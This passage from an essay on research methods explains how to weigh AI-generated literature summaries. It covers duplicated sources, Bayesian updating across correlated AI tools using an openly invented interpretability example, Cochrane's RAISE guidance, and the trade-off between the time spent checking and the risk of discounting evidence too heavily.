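The researcher can now count the independent sources of support that remain. Suppose the tool's twelve citations are seven articles that report one survey, three papers by one team about a single experiment, and two essays with separate arguments. The summary then rests on one survey, one experiment and two arguments. Only the survey measures what alignment researchers expect, but the experiment and the arguments matter more for judging whether interpretability will work.

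Research tools often don't show which citations rely on the same data. EPPI Centre's *Evaluating new LLM based tools*, a presentation from a British research group that studies review methods, notes that the tools' reports summarize original studies alongside systematic reviews. If a review already includes a study, a report that cites both may count the same data twice. A researcher can avoid this by listing the original data sets and noting which citations rely on each.

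### Update on what remains

Sometimes the researcher finds no survey that settles what experts think, and the only evidence left is the tool's reading of the literature. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The claim is that most alignment researchers expect interpretability to keep catching deception in systems much stronger than today's. The researcher initially gives this a 30% probability and uses the weaker of the two tools imagined earlier, which returns "yes" for 80% of true claims of this kind and 50% of false ones. As before, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and it raises the probability to about 41%.

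Two more equally reliable tools also return "yes". If the three were independent, the researcher would multiply by 1.6 three times, for a combined ratio of about 4.1 and a probability of about 64%. But the tools probably share training data and sources. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the three tools are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.36, independent tools. Raising 1.6 to the power of 1.36 gives a ratio of about 1.9 and a probability of about 45%.

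| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 30% |
| One tool says "yes" | 1.6 | 41% |
| Three say "yes", treated as independent | 4.1 | 64% |
| Three say "yes", correlation of 0.6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Two say "yes" and one says "no" | 1.02 | Just over 30% |

A single "no" almost cancels two "yes" answers, because these tools answer "no" to only 20% of true claims. A researcher who asks three tools and reports only the two "yes" answers therefore leaves out the most informative one.

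Using the effective number as an exponent is a heuristic, because the formula describes numerical estimates and each tool here answers only "yes". The exponent is exact in the special case where the sources all report the same number and their errors are normally distributed and equally correlated. With yes-or-no answers, the result depends on how the tools come to agree.

Suppose the three tools sometimes all repeat one shared answer and otherwise answer independently. If they share an answer 60% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, the researcher should give the claim about a 46% chance of being true, very close to the heuristic's 45%. But a popular, mistaken article might make them share an answer 90% of the time when the claim is false and only 30% of the time when it is true. The correct probability is then about 36%, less than after a single "yes" from one tool. If those two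 rates are swapped, it is about 58%, even though the average correlation is 0.6 in all three cases.

The value of 0.6 is also a guess, but the calculation is still a useful warning against relying on the 64% figure. A researcher can treat several tools that agree as slightly better evidence than one.

Checking one tool's answer can provide better evidence than asking two more tools. Suppose that half of the tool's false "yes" answers come from going along with the question. If the researcher accepts a "yes" only when the tool also rejects the opposite claim, the tool might pass this test 70% of the time when the claim is true and 25% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio rises to 2.8 and the probability that the claim is true rises to about 55%, higher than it would be if three unchecked tools with a correlation of 0.6 all answered "yes".

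### What evidence-synthesis bodies advise

Organisations that review research for a living also vary their advice by task. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, follows a set of guidelines called Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). The March 2026 version sorts uses of AI into five grades:

- Acceptable for use, if the reviewers acknowledge and allow for limitations.
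- Human verification required, which usually means that a person reads the whole output.
- Requires validation within the review, which means testing the tool on that review's own material.
- Exploratory and supplementary use, as a starting point or an addition to established methods.
- Not acceptable for use.

Under these guidelines, reviewers may use AI agents to get an early sense of the literature but not for the formal search. They may also use a language model to draft a review plan, but a person has to check it.

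The most relevant advice for AI summaries is "Summarisation is not synthesis", from a slide in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* by Thomas and Hair, who work on review methods. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* explains that synthesis requires someone to consider whether studies can validly be combined and to test how robust the result is, and that a model that summarizes text does neither. Nested Knowledge reads RAISE as not recommending AI for summarizing information across several studies. The company sells review software and warns that its account is only an interpretation, but it had no product for that task, so it had little to gain from being lenient.

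In *Right tool, right job*, Cochrane's June 2026 advice to reviewers, Flemyng recommends that they "proceed with mitigations" whenever they use a tool built on a language model. They must either check the tool's output or validate the tool within their review. A researcher reading an AI summary can check it by tracing the important claims, and can use the 20-claim audit as a small validation.

Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for when an AI tool is good enough, so a Cochrane study trying AI tools in about 15 review updates had to set its own limits. It will stop using a tool for data extraction if the tool makes major errors in more than 3% of cases or captures less than 92% of the data. A 20-claim audit is far too small to show that a summary meets those limits.

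*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint policy of Cochrane and three similar organisations. Review authors remain responsible for their reviews and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including text on the overall strength of the evidence. They should give the tool's name, version and date of use, their reason for using it, and its limitations. A researcher who passes an AI summary to colleagues could attach the same details and the results of any checks, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attached the critical review to its reactor study.

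This advice is itself expert opinion, and it was meant for formal reviews that follow a protocol and take months. It sets too high a standard for someone who wants a quick, rough idea of a debate, but it fits much better when a summary will influence a grant, a policy or the release of an AI system.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Someone could reasonably object that a summary is pointless if the reader has to check it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article took 46 seconds per claim. At that speed, an audit of 20 claims takes about 15 minutes and a full check of 50 takes under 40. But those articles were short, written for the public and already open on the screen. Technical papers would more realistically take five minutes per claim, so the audit would take an hour and 40 minutes and the full check more than four hours.

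Checking need not take long, because most claims in a summary do not affect any decision. The researcher writing the grant proposal might need to trace only three claims. The climate scientists who wrote a report with a Gemini assistant corrected its draft thoroughly and still worked, by their own rough estimate, at least twice as fast as usual.

Lahlou and colleagues found that AI saved less time than one would expect, and that users could correct most of its faults only if they knew the field well enough to notice them. People get that knowledge by reading the literature, which is the work they wanted AI to reduce.

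This is largely right about omissions and slanted conclusions, but it applies less to the other checks. A newcomer to alignment can see that the source has "may" where the summary has "will", or that a tool has answered "yes" to opposite questions, but can't easily tell that the best paper is missing. A newcomer who wants to use a claim that the field agrees can therefore sensibly ask a specialist, cite a survey directly, or leave the claim out.

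How long a researcher spends checking a summary should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Flemyng and colleagues likewise ask reviewers to consider who will use a review and how much error those users can tolerate. A summary used to decide what to read next may need no checking, because a bad recommendation wastes only an afternoon.

### Does heavy discounting waste good evidence?

A researcher can discount an AI summary too heavily. Suppose a tool's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 9, but the researcher treats it as 1.6. Starting from 30%, the researcher ends up at 41% instead of 79%. Treating a ratio of 1.6 as 9 produces the opposite error, 79% instead of 41%. Under a score based on squared error, both mistakes add the same average penalty, so a heavy discount is safer only where misplaced confidence does more harm than misplaced doubt, as it probably would in a decision to release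 a dangerous AI system.

People sometimes give AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists gave AI advice less weight than its information justified.

Their own experiment found a more complicated pattern. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21, before and after an AI assistant gave its opinion. Participants changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI disagreed with them, and less when they had been unsure.

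A fixed likelihood ratio produces only a small change when a summary is very surprising. A ratio of 1.6 raises a reader's confidence in a claim from 30% to 41%, but from 2% to only about 3%. If readers treat summaries as these participants treated the assistant, they will instead make their largest changes when a summary contradicts something they had good reason to believe. A very surprising summary needs more checking before the reader changes their mind, while someone who is unsure can reasonably move a little on an unchecked one.

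Refusing AI help also has risks, because people make mistakes without it. One person screening abstracts for a quick review has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to the joint position statement by Flemyng and colleagues, which suggests using AI as a second screener. A researcher who ignores a tool's list of papers because the tool's conclusions are unreliable could miss the survey that answers the question.
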